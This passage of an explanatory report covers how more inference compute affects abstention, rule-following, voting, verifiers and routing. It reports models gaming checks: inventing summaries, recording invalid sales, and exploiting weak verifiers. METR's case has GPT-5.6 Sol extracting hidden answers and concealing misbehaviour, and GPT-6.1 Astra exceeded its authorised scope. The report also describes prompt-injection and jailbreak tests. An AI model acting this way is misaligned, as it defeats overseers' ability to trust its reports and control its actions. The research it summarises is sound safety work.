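The effect of training is clearer when researchers compare a reasoning model with the standard model it was built on. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for two pairs of models, using 20 datasets that include over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some of these questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail, such as a question about a dog's medicine that doesn't give the dog's weight.

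The reasoning models, built on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, were on average 24% worse at abstaining when they should. They were worse even in mathematics and science, where they often made up the missing details.

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied the thinking budget of s1.1, the model built on Qwen, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With larger budgets, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but its abstention did not improve on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. The other reasoning model showed the same trend, while OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results at different effort settings. So a larger budget did not restore the abstention lost in training, and sometimes reduced it further.

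The Tülu 3 models help show which stage of training reduces abstention, because their developers released a version after each one. The early stages improved abstention on most kinds of question, though not on those with missing context. Abstention declined after the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only definite, correct answers teaches models to give definite answers to every question.

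All these models are old by current standards, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar gap between newer reasoning models and their standard versions, and also attributes it to the fine-tuning. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, so that reasoning costs customers at least as much even though it cannot find an answer.

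Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning training must have this effect. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the conflicting results. One group found that training on worked examples and then applying reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after training on examples.

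Agents can also invent actions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) discusses a study in which Yin and colleagues gave models requests with either no tool or only an irrelevant one available. Reinforcement learning for reasoning made the models call unavailable tools more often, even when the training used only school mathematics problems and no tools. Ravikumar's explanation is that a model rewarded only for correct numbers learns to always produce something. But training cannot be the whole cause, because the problem also grew when Yin and colleagues merely prompted a model to reason.

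### Getting models to say that they cannot tell

Models often detect missing information without mentioning it in their answers. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

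Thinking can help close this gap. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on 1,404 matched pairs of questions about simulated physics videos. One question in each pair has a definite answer, and the other has none because a wall hides the outcome, the video stops too early, or the question is faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 49% of the unanswerable questions with thinking on, compared with 34% with thinking off. It also wrongly declined 1.5% of the answerable ones, up from 0.9%. Results varied little across three runs of the full test, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise.

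Other models did not benefit in the same way. The table also shows results for a prompt instructing models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

| Model | Abstention, ordinary prompt | Abstention, explicit instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 34% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL Think | 29% | 74% |
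| GPT-5, reasoning off | 12% | 66% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 10% | 57% |

The instruction had a larger effect than thinking in every family. The two Qwen models are separate versions rather than two settings of one model. The thinking version abstained less often than the other under the ordinary prompt but more often with the instruction. Its reasoning training seems to have weakened its tendency to abstain more than its ability to detect that an answer is impossible.

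Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both standard and reasoning models. Such an instruction adds a few tokens, far fewer than a higher effort setting does, but it can make a weak model too cautious. With the instruction, the small model Gemma 4 E4B abstained on 76% of the unanswerable questions in TRAPSBench but also declined 26% of the answerable ones. A prompt like this therefore needs testing on both kinds of question.

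## Does more computation make a model keep to its rules?

More reasoning helps a model resist people who try to talk it out of a clear rule. It helps much less when the rule is vague, and it does not reliably stop a model from breaking rules on its own to finish a task. In some tests, models with more reasoning broke the rules slightly more often.

An agent can break a rule and still get the right result. If a customer service agent refunds the correct amount without verifying who is asking, it will pass a test based only on the final booking records, even though the money may have gone to a thief. On τ-bench, more capable models generally broke fewer rules, but comparing different models doesn't show how extra reasoning affects rule-following in a single model.

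### How reasoning could help

The main study of this question is OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). It lists what a model needs to behave safely when someone is trying to manipulate it. The model must distinguish its instructions from the text it is processing. Someone must have written a rule that covers the case, and the model must know that rule and apply it to a request that may look unlike anything in its training.

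Their experiments test only whether the model applies the rule, and they conclude that inference compute helps it do so. They compare the model to a judge, who may decide better with more time but does not write the law. In one example, the instructions told the model to ignore a marked block of text, which contained a claim that the answer was 42. In its reasoning, the model first treated 42 as a possible answer, then identified the claim as part of the marked block and calculated the correct product, 3,498.

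Longer reasoning probably helps much less when the rule is ambiguous or the model never learned it, just as more reasoning cannot supply a birthday the model never learned.

### OpenAI's tests of resistance to manipulation

Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two reasoning models from 2024, varying how much the models reasoned and how strong the attacks were. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

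As models reasoned more, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero on most of the tasks that had a clear rule and a clear test of whether the model had broken it. These tasks included arithmetic with misleading text to ignore and web pages with planted instructions. Stronger attacks took more reasoning to resist. In a few tests, the success rate rose before it fell, probably because a model needs some reasoning to follow an attacker's more complicated instructions.

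More reasoning had mixed results on requests for harmful information, where even human graders often disagree about what breaks the policy. It helped against a fixed set of 35 known attack techniques, but made little difference against an automated attacker, which learned from its failures and succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute. Zaremba and colleagues blame the grading, because many of the answers counted as harmful did not clearly break OpenAI's policies. They may be right, but most companies' policies also have grey areas, and this test provides no evidence that more reasoning resolves them.

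OpenAI also had forty people who didn't know how much compute o1-preview was using attack the model. They found 20 successful attacks at each of five compute levels, then tried each attack at the other four.

| Compute level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

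The figures for attacks from other levels may overstate the benefit of more reasoning. Level 5, the highest, was tested with attacks from levels 1 to 4, while level 1 was tested with attacks from levels 2 to 5. If beating a model that reasons more takes a stronger attack, level 1 was tested with a stronger set.

More computation also offers limited protection against a persistent attacker. If every attempt were independent and had the average chance of success for its level of computation, an attacker with 50 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once at the lowest level and a 90% chance at the highest.

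More reasoning helped on average, but unusually long reasoning was a bad sign, as in Hägele and colleagues' work on inconsistent errors. At every compute level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the median case. Unusually short reasoning can also be a warning, because some attacks work by getting the model to think less. These attacks were much more effective against o1-mini than against o1-preview. Operators who record token use can watch for unusually long or short reasoning.

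### When other people can read the reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated this kind of test on 12 open-weight models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. When they judged only the final answer, their results agreed with OpenAI's. With the largest budget, QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions about 75% of the time, up from 35%, and protected a secret in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed; Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% at every budget.

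Wu and colleagues attribute the first gain mainly to their prompts, which told the models to ignore any other instructions in the data. This fits OpenAI's account, since the models were given a clear rule and only had to apply it.

The results reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning itself. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from customers, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it, and some commercial services show it too. With planted instructions, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed clean fell from about 90% at the smallest budget to below 20% at the largest. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token has at least a probability $p$ of containing something forbidden, then after $L$ tokens

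$$\Pr(\text{at least one slip}) \ge 1-(1-p)^L$$

If the chance $p$ of a slip is one in 10,000 at each token, independently of the others, the chance of at least one slip is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000.

This scoring method almost guarantees that longer reasoning looks worse, because a single slip counts as a failure whatever the model writes afterward. A model fails even if it repeats a password while deciding not to reveal it. Whether such a slip matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants to change the final answer gains little from the reasoning, but a password that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked.

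Hiding the reasoning solves only part of the problem. If a model can use tools while it reasons, it may take a harmful action before it writes an answer. In a simulation, one model's resistance fell from 100% to about 87% as its budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The result is preliminary because the models did not use real tools. People can also extract hidden reasoning. In a 2025 competition, participants extracted it at least ten times from each of two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

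Extra compute is also a poor substitute for safety training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra compute adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and suggests training models on examples of attacks so that the compute helps more. Hu and colleagues cite work in which forcing shorter reasoning made answers less harmful. They also cite evidence that the models already have enough safety knowledge but fail to use it while reasoning.

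### Breaking rules to get a better score

A model may also break rules when nobody is attacking it, for example through specification gaming, which means scoring well through an action that the developer or user did not intend. *The Troy Moment* (2026) identifies persistence as a precursor, because a model that keeps working after it runs out of legitimate options may start looking for a loophole. More reasoning could help a model find a dishonest shortcut or lead it to reconsider one.

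Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested this in eight settings. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty, and the model could pass an automatic check by inventing a summary of the missing article. In another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales.

All six models tested at both low and high effort gamed the task more often at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, all six would move in that direction by chance about once in 64 times. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because the models faced the same eight settings and their results are not fully independent. Every model also gamed the task less often at high effort in at least one setting. In the setting with a sales quota, for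 example, the Claude models used invalid sales to reach the quota less often at high effort, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often.

Turning reasoning off does not reliably prevent gaming either, since the two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates of gaming without it. Training had a larger effect than reasoning effort. In four pairs of open-weight models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Part of that increase may reflect greater ability, because before this training the models often made too little progress in the more complicated settings to cheat. Forbidding the shortcut, or letting the model give up, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

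Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a sharper effect of effort in a narrower test. They asked models for a general rule explaining which toy trains travel east, such as "trains with a red car". Some answers just listed the eastbound trains, and a weak verifier accepted them. The researchers caught these answers by renaming the trains, which breaks a list but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini produced no such shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

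These figures are counts from one type of puzzle, so they may not carry over to other work. At high effort, 70% of the shortcuts came from the hardest quarter of the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also found that most models cheated more as puzzle games got harder. This matters because users are most likely to raise the effort setting on hard tasks.

Extra effort can increase both honest success and cheating. In a hypothetical example, a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly at low effort, and at high effort it solves 70 honestly and cheats on 10 more. The model appears to gain 20 points under a weak verifier, but only 10 come from honest solutions. A stricter verifier would correct the score, and using one in training may prevent the cheating. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, and only the copy trained with a weak verifier learned to take shortcuts.

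The evidence on this kind of cheating is still limited. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the case for it only "weakly plausible", because the two studies behind that rating found low rates of cheating and used artificial conditions.

### How METR scored cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 case shows how much cheating can distort a measurement of capability. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden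 tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work that a customer could not use. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. For someone deciding what to delegate, 11.3 hours is the most relevant of the three, but METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate could differ considerably in another company's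 system.

The three estimates differ only in how METR scored the attempts. They show that a capable model can raise its score by breaking rules, but not that more inference compute makes it do so.

METR also noted that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, but warned that a future model with far fewer visible violations might have learned to evade detection. A drop in recorded violations is therefore not enough to show that a model keeps to its rules better. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

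### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. It also fell short in reporting its work to users. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

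Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. A more persistent model will finish more tasks, but it may also carry on when it should stop and ask.

This case shows that a model can be capable without reliably following its rules. It is not evidence that inference compute affects rule-following, because OpenAI was judging a new model rather than comparing one model at different effort settings.

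## Answering many times: voting, checking and escalation

The more times a model answers a question, the more likely it is that at least one answer is right, but the user still has to find that answer. Voting finds it only when it is the model's most common answer. Checking can work on harder questions too, but a verifier that accepts wrong answers limits how much extra attempts can help.

### Majority voting

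Suppose a question has two possible answers, each attempt is right with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent. The chance that most of five attempts are right is

$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,p^{i}(1-p)^{5-i}$$

If a single answer has a 70% chance of being right, voting raises that chance to 84%, but if it has a 40% chance, voting lowers it to 32%. Outcome consistency rises in both cases, from 0.16 to 0.45 and from 0.04 to 0.13, even though accuracy falls in the second. On a workload split evenly between the two kinds of question, accuracy would rise only from 55% to 58%.

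When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its wrong answers vary widely, the right answer will nearly always win. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 45% of the time, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. With enough votes, accuracy settles at the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

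Majority voting can fail on many problems that the model answers correctly at least once. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model, on the MATH set of competition problems. The accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%, although at least one of the model's many answers was right on 98% of the problems.

Estimates based on average accuracy also overstate how much repetition helps. The same model solved an average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time. The measured rate was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding a second model may not help with those, since Gemma-7B tended to struggle with the same problems, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.80 with Llama's.

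### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Many systems also measure confidence by how often answers agree. They accept an answer if most attempts agree on it, and otherwise send the question to a person or a more expensive model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this practice on 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. Fifty-three graduate students ran the models, and each collected 50 answers to every question they were assigned.

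The table shows the GPQA results. "High agreement" means that at least 80% of the 50 answers were the same.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Results with high agreement | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 76% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 79% | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 48% | 77% | 48% |

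GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed most often, yet it was slightly less accurate than the cheaper mini model. Its majority answer was wrong in 52% of all cases and 48% of high-agreement cases, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate just slightly. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since these figures imply that the remaining answers were wrong about 65% of the time. Across all models and both benchmarks, the rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was modest, from 0.20 to 0.59. It was higher on AIME for every model, probably because wrong answers can spread across about a thousand numbers there, compared with three options on the other benchmark.

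Part of the agreement on GPQA was on the option's letter rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content as before on only 56% of them, and the mini model's on 35%. Both models chose "D" too rarely, regardless of what it contained.

A smaller check, using ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions, found a similar pattern in newer Claude models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached high agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. With so few questions, the ranking of the two models is uncertain.

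Agreement between different companies' models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 got 14 of the same questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (71%), compared with the 38% expected from how often each model picks each wrong letter. Errors in the answer key may account for some of the overlap. On one question, all four models chose D where the key lists B.

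The 48% figure is not a reliable estimate for current systems. The GPT-4.1 models date from 2025 and do not reason at length before answering. The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the model versions. A repeat on 48 questions, with versions recorded, again found that GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, although both models were 48% accurate. There is therefore fairly good evidence that agreement can rise without accuracy, but a company would need to measure the error rate on its own questions.

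### Verifiers that make mistakes

A verifier can pick out a right answer even if the model rarely gives it. Suppose an attempt is right with probability $p$, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $f$. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

$$\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 80% of the time on tasks the model solves on 30% of attempts, but only 33% of the time on tasks it solves on 5% of attempts. The table assumes an even mix of these two kinds of task and a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer or the system reaches its limit.

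| Limit on attempts | Tasks that return an answer | Returned answers that are right | Right answers per 100 tasks | Wrong answers per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 67% | 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 71% | 63% | 45 | 27 |
| 20 | 98% | 57% | 56 | 42 |

More attempts produce more right answers, but also five times as many wrong ones that pass the check. The share of accepted answers that are right falls because the easy tasks finish early, leaving later attempts mostly for tasks on which an accepted answer is usually wrong. Answers accepted on the first attempt are right 67% of the time, compared with 41% for those accepted on the tenth. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit here is six attempts, even ignoring the cost of inference.

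A better verifier would help more than more attempts would. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%, a system limited to 20 attempts per task would return 78 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 tasks.

Stroebl and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Letting a model keep trying until it succeeds requires a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. Formal proof checkers come close, but software tests and language-model judges do not. For the coding problems in the paper, the best number of attempts was often small.

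Iyengar later derived an exact formula for the chance of submitting a right answer within $N$ attempts, when the system chooses at random among the accepted ones:

$$S_N=\frac{pt}{s}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right],\qquad s=pt+(1-p)f$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any one attempt. As attempts increase, the bracket approaches 1, so the constant fraction in front is the limit for that task. The verifier's false acceptances matter little when $N$ is small and $f$ is low, so a trial with a few attempts can make a checking system look better than it will be with hundreds.

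*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) supports the concern about late acceptances with evidence from real verifiers. Human experts rechecked answers that had passed a verifier and found that the share of wrong answers grew with the number of attempts a question had needed. Language-model judges missed some of these errors. A company can record how many attempts each accepted answer took and send those that took many to a person for review.

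Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because judges tend to be fooled by the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. As an invented example, suppose that 15% of wrong answers each fool two-thirds of judges and the rest fool none. A single judge then accepts 10% of wrong answers, but the majority of a large panel accepts 15%, an increase of half. If a single judge already accepts 95% of right answers, the panel can increase that by only about a twentieth, so a larger share of the answers it accepts are wrong. A panel does harm when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, which happened with the real judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

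Verifiers often reject right answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard grading script for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that looks for the phrase "The answer is" and marks many correct answers wrong because they use different words. Such rejections cause less trouble if the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers, because the system can try again. With the 10% rate of false acceptances above, though, halving $t$ lowers the share of right answers among those accepted on the easier tasks from 80% to 67%.

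In best-of-n selection, a system submits the attempt with the highest score rather than any attempt that passes. The limit on accuracy then depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are right. If a verifier gives its top scores to a few plausible mistakes, making more attempts increases the chance that the system will submit one of them.

A trained verifier can greatly outperform voting when the answers include both right and wrong ones. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that its verifier cut the rate of wrong selections among 32 answers from 24.7% to 3.1% on Countdown, a number puzzle. The comparison covers only prompts with at least one right and one wrong answer, so the gain in accuracy across all prompts would be smaller.

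### Many separate attempts or one agent

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared separate attempts with agents on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, spending up to $2 per problem. For the separate attempts, they repeatedly asked a model for a complete program. One agent method gave the whole budget to SWE-agent, a scaffold that lets the model run and debug its code, and the other split the budget among three such agents. Separate attempts solved more problems at every budget, and also did better for the same number of model calls.

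Their reasoning for comparing methods starts from the chance that every attempt fails. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$ dollars, repeating it within a large fixed budget works best for the method with the highest value of

$$\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{c}$$

In a worked example with invented numbers, a single attempt costs 5 cents and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs 50 cents and succeeds 80% of the time. Ten single attempts cost as much as one agent run and, if they are independent, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. For each dollar spent on independent repeats, the natural log of the failure probability falls by 7.1 with single attempts and by 3.2 with the agent.

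The formula applies to one problem whose chance of success is known and stays the same. It is of little use for problems that a model can never solve in a single attempt but might solve by running code. Agents also had a cost disadvantage. On one easier problem, their cost grew nearly with the square of the number of calls, even with discounts for cached input. The most common cause of failed runs, as judged by GPT-4.1, was a slow algorithm that the agent never replaced with a better approach.

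Codeforces' official judge checked every program, and a problem counted as solved if any submission passed, so the result shows that separate attempts are good value when a nearly perfect check is free. Without such a check, a user would have to choose among many programs that all look plausible. Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they do not claim that their conclusion holds for software projects where a model must navigate many files. The models they name, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are old. Newer models might narrow the gap, since they made better use of long runs in the AI Security Institute's tests.

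Repetition is less attractive when each attempt is an agent run. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested several methods with Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, GSM8K and FEVER. In FEVER, the model judges whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Each cell shows accuracy, with mean tokens per task in brackets.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
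|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3% (9,162) | 62.2% (3,508) | 75.7% (3,720) |
| One run, then one revision of the answer | 39.2% (12,399) | 63.7% (5,996) | 85.9% (4,752) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% (27,846) | 63.3% (10,752) | 79.2% (11,434) |
| Up to seven tries, stopping at the right answer | 46.0% (46,567) | 78.4% (18,715) | 84.7% (5,676) |

Voting tripled token use. It gained six points on HotpotQA but only about one on FEVER, well within the variation between repeated runs. On GSM8K, a single revision gained ten points and used less than half as many tokens as voting. Revising the reasoning can fix a mistake on GSM8K because the task needs little outside information, but it cannot supply a document that the agent failed to find.

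A customer could not obtain the result in the last row, because the experiment used the known answers to decide when to stop. On FEVER, for example, which has only three labels, even random guessing would find the right one within seven tries 94% of the time.

### Choosing between cheap and expensive models

A system can use several models instead of asking one model many times. A router chooses a model for each question before any of them answers. A cascade asks a cheap model first and escalates to a more expensive one if the answer looks doubtful.

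Whether escalation is worthwhile depends on how well the check catches the cheap model's wrong answers and how many of those questions the expensive model can solve. Suppose a cheap model costs 1 cent per question and gets 70% right, while an expensive model costs 10 cents and gets 90% right, solving everything the cheap one does and two thirds of the rest. If the system escalates exactly the questions the cheap model got wrong, it also gets 90% right, at an average cost of 4 cents per question. If it escalates the same number of questions at random, it gets only 76% right at the same cost.

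Ding simulated a cascade that used agreement as the check and found a case in which escalation was not worthwhile. The cascade reached 36% accuracy at best, compared with 34% for random escalation. Always using the mid-priced model, GPT-4.1 mini, gave 40%, and always using GPT-4.1 gave 33%. The paper labels these as GPQA results, but they match the averages over GPQA and AIME much better. Either way, the most expensive model was no more accurate than the mid-priced one, so sending it the hardest questions could not help much. A company should therefore test the expensive model on the questions that the cheap one fails, since its overall score may not predict its accuracy on those questions.

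Fowler and colleagues estimated how much a system could gain from perfect selection among 21 models. They call the best achievable accuracy at each cost the Capability Frontier. The first row of the table shows the most accurate single model on each of their 16 benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average reduction in errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.4% | n/a | $0.17 |
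| Perfect router | 88.8% | 54% | $0.08 |
| One answer from each model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | $0.93 |
| Ten answers from each model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | $9.34 |

The perfect router, which is given every model's true chance of success on every prompt, could also match the best single model's accuracy at 85% lower cost. Real routers have to predict these chances from the prompt, so the 54% and 85% figures are upper limits on what they might achieve.

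The 82% figure depends on the even stronger assumptions that the judge makes no mistakes and costs nothing. The paper's abstract describes the comparison as matched in cost, but the method with ten answers costs about 55 times as much as the best single model. Fowler and colleagues expect that a system could reduce the cost by asking models one at a time and stopping at the first right answer, but they did not test this.

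The 82% is also an average of the reductions on each benchmark, so removing the last few errors on an easy benchmark counts as much as removing nearly all the errors on a hard one. On one set of Python problems, a rise in accuracy from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction in errors. The average error rate fell from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%.

A perfect judge also counts lucky guesses as successes. On GPQA Diamond, choosing from one answer by each of the 21 models, it scored 100%. With four options per question, 21 random guesses would include the right one 99.8% of the time, so that score shows almost nothing about what the models can do together.

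An imperfect judge would lose much of the gain on the hard questions. The verifier from the worked example accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 10% of the 210 answers to a question are right, it would accept nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Routing can help only if different models solve different questions, and the paper shows that they do. It remains unclear how much of the potential gain a real router or judge can deliver, and independent tests would be valuable because the researchers have ties to Martian.

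### Deciding when to stop

A system can save compute by sampling fewer answers to questions that don't need many. Agreement among answers is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling than for judging correctness. In a simulation on the stored answers, Ding stopped sampling once the answers agreed. This used an average of 19.8 answers per question instead of 50, with the same error rate of 60.3%. Stopping early still returns a wrong answer when the samples agree on one.

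Where a reliable check exists, the question is how to divide a fixed number of attempts among the tasks before any of them begins. If each attempt at a task has a chance $p$ of success, allowing $k+1$ attempts instead of $k$ raises the chance of solving it by

$$p(1-p)^k$$

A second, independent attempt raises the chance of at least one success by 9 percentage points on a task with a 90% chance of success per attempt, 21 points on one with a 30% chance, and about 1 point on one with a 1% chance. The extra compute should therefore go first to the task of medium difficulty.

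This requires an estimate of $p$ for each question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish $p$ from the chance that one particular answer is right. A model may get a question right once by luck, so even knowing for certain whether that answer was right would be a poor guide to its next ten attempts. They trained small classifiers to estimate $p$ from a model's internal activity before it answered. Dividing a fixed number of attempts among the questions according to either these estimates or the model's own stated estimates solved more problems than dividing them equally.

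Companies can also use a small set of graded examples to decide how to divide their budget. Iyengar used such a set to choose the models, the number of attempts and the amount of checking. The choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

The same idea applies within a single attempt, where a model may keep reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Stopping as soon as the model looks confident is risky. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model using this rule was 44% accurate on hard mathematics problems, against 55% with full reasoning. The paper's alternative method asks the model for a provisional answer at each step and stops when recent answers agree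 and confidence has stayed high. Across four models, it saved 21% to 30% of tokens on average and lost one to two percentage points of accuracy on mathematics.

In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to control the loss in advance. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity to predict whether stopping now would give the same answer as reasoning to the end. They then used separate examples to set a stopping threshold that should keep the rate of changed answers below a chosen limit.

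The method saved up to 60% of reasoning tokens, with little loss of accuracy, on questions like those used to train it. On three other benchmarks, it saved at most 20%. The 60% figure comes from only 50 test questions, and the statistical guarantee holds only if the examples used to set the threshold resemble the questions the model handles in use. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the full reasoning, which may itself be wrong. A classifier trained to predict correctness was overconfident, partly because the model could not answer some questions however long it reasoned. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface cannot add it themselves.

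## Long tasks and the accumulation of errors

A small chance of failure at each step adds up to a large one over a long task. If all $n$ steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the task succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. A 90% success rate for the whole task requires about 99.9% per step for 100 steps, and about 99.99% for 1,000.

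Agents often don't follow this formula because they can recover from mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks.

Mistakes can also share a cause. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions on one task in ten and then gets a tenth of the steps wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes. It still fails on 1% of steps overall, yet it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, because the errors fall together in a few of them. For two steps that each fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the exact rule is

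$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \text{Cov}$$

where Cov is the covariance between the two failures, which is positive when they tend to occur together. For a given failure rate per step, then, clustered errors make a long task more likely to succeed.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

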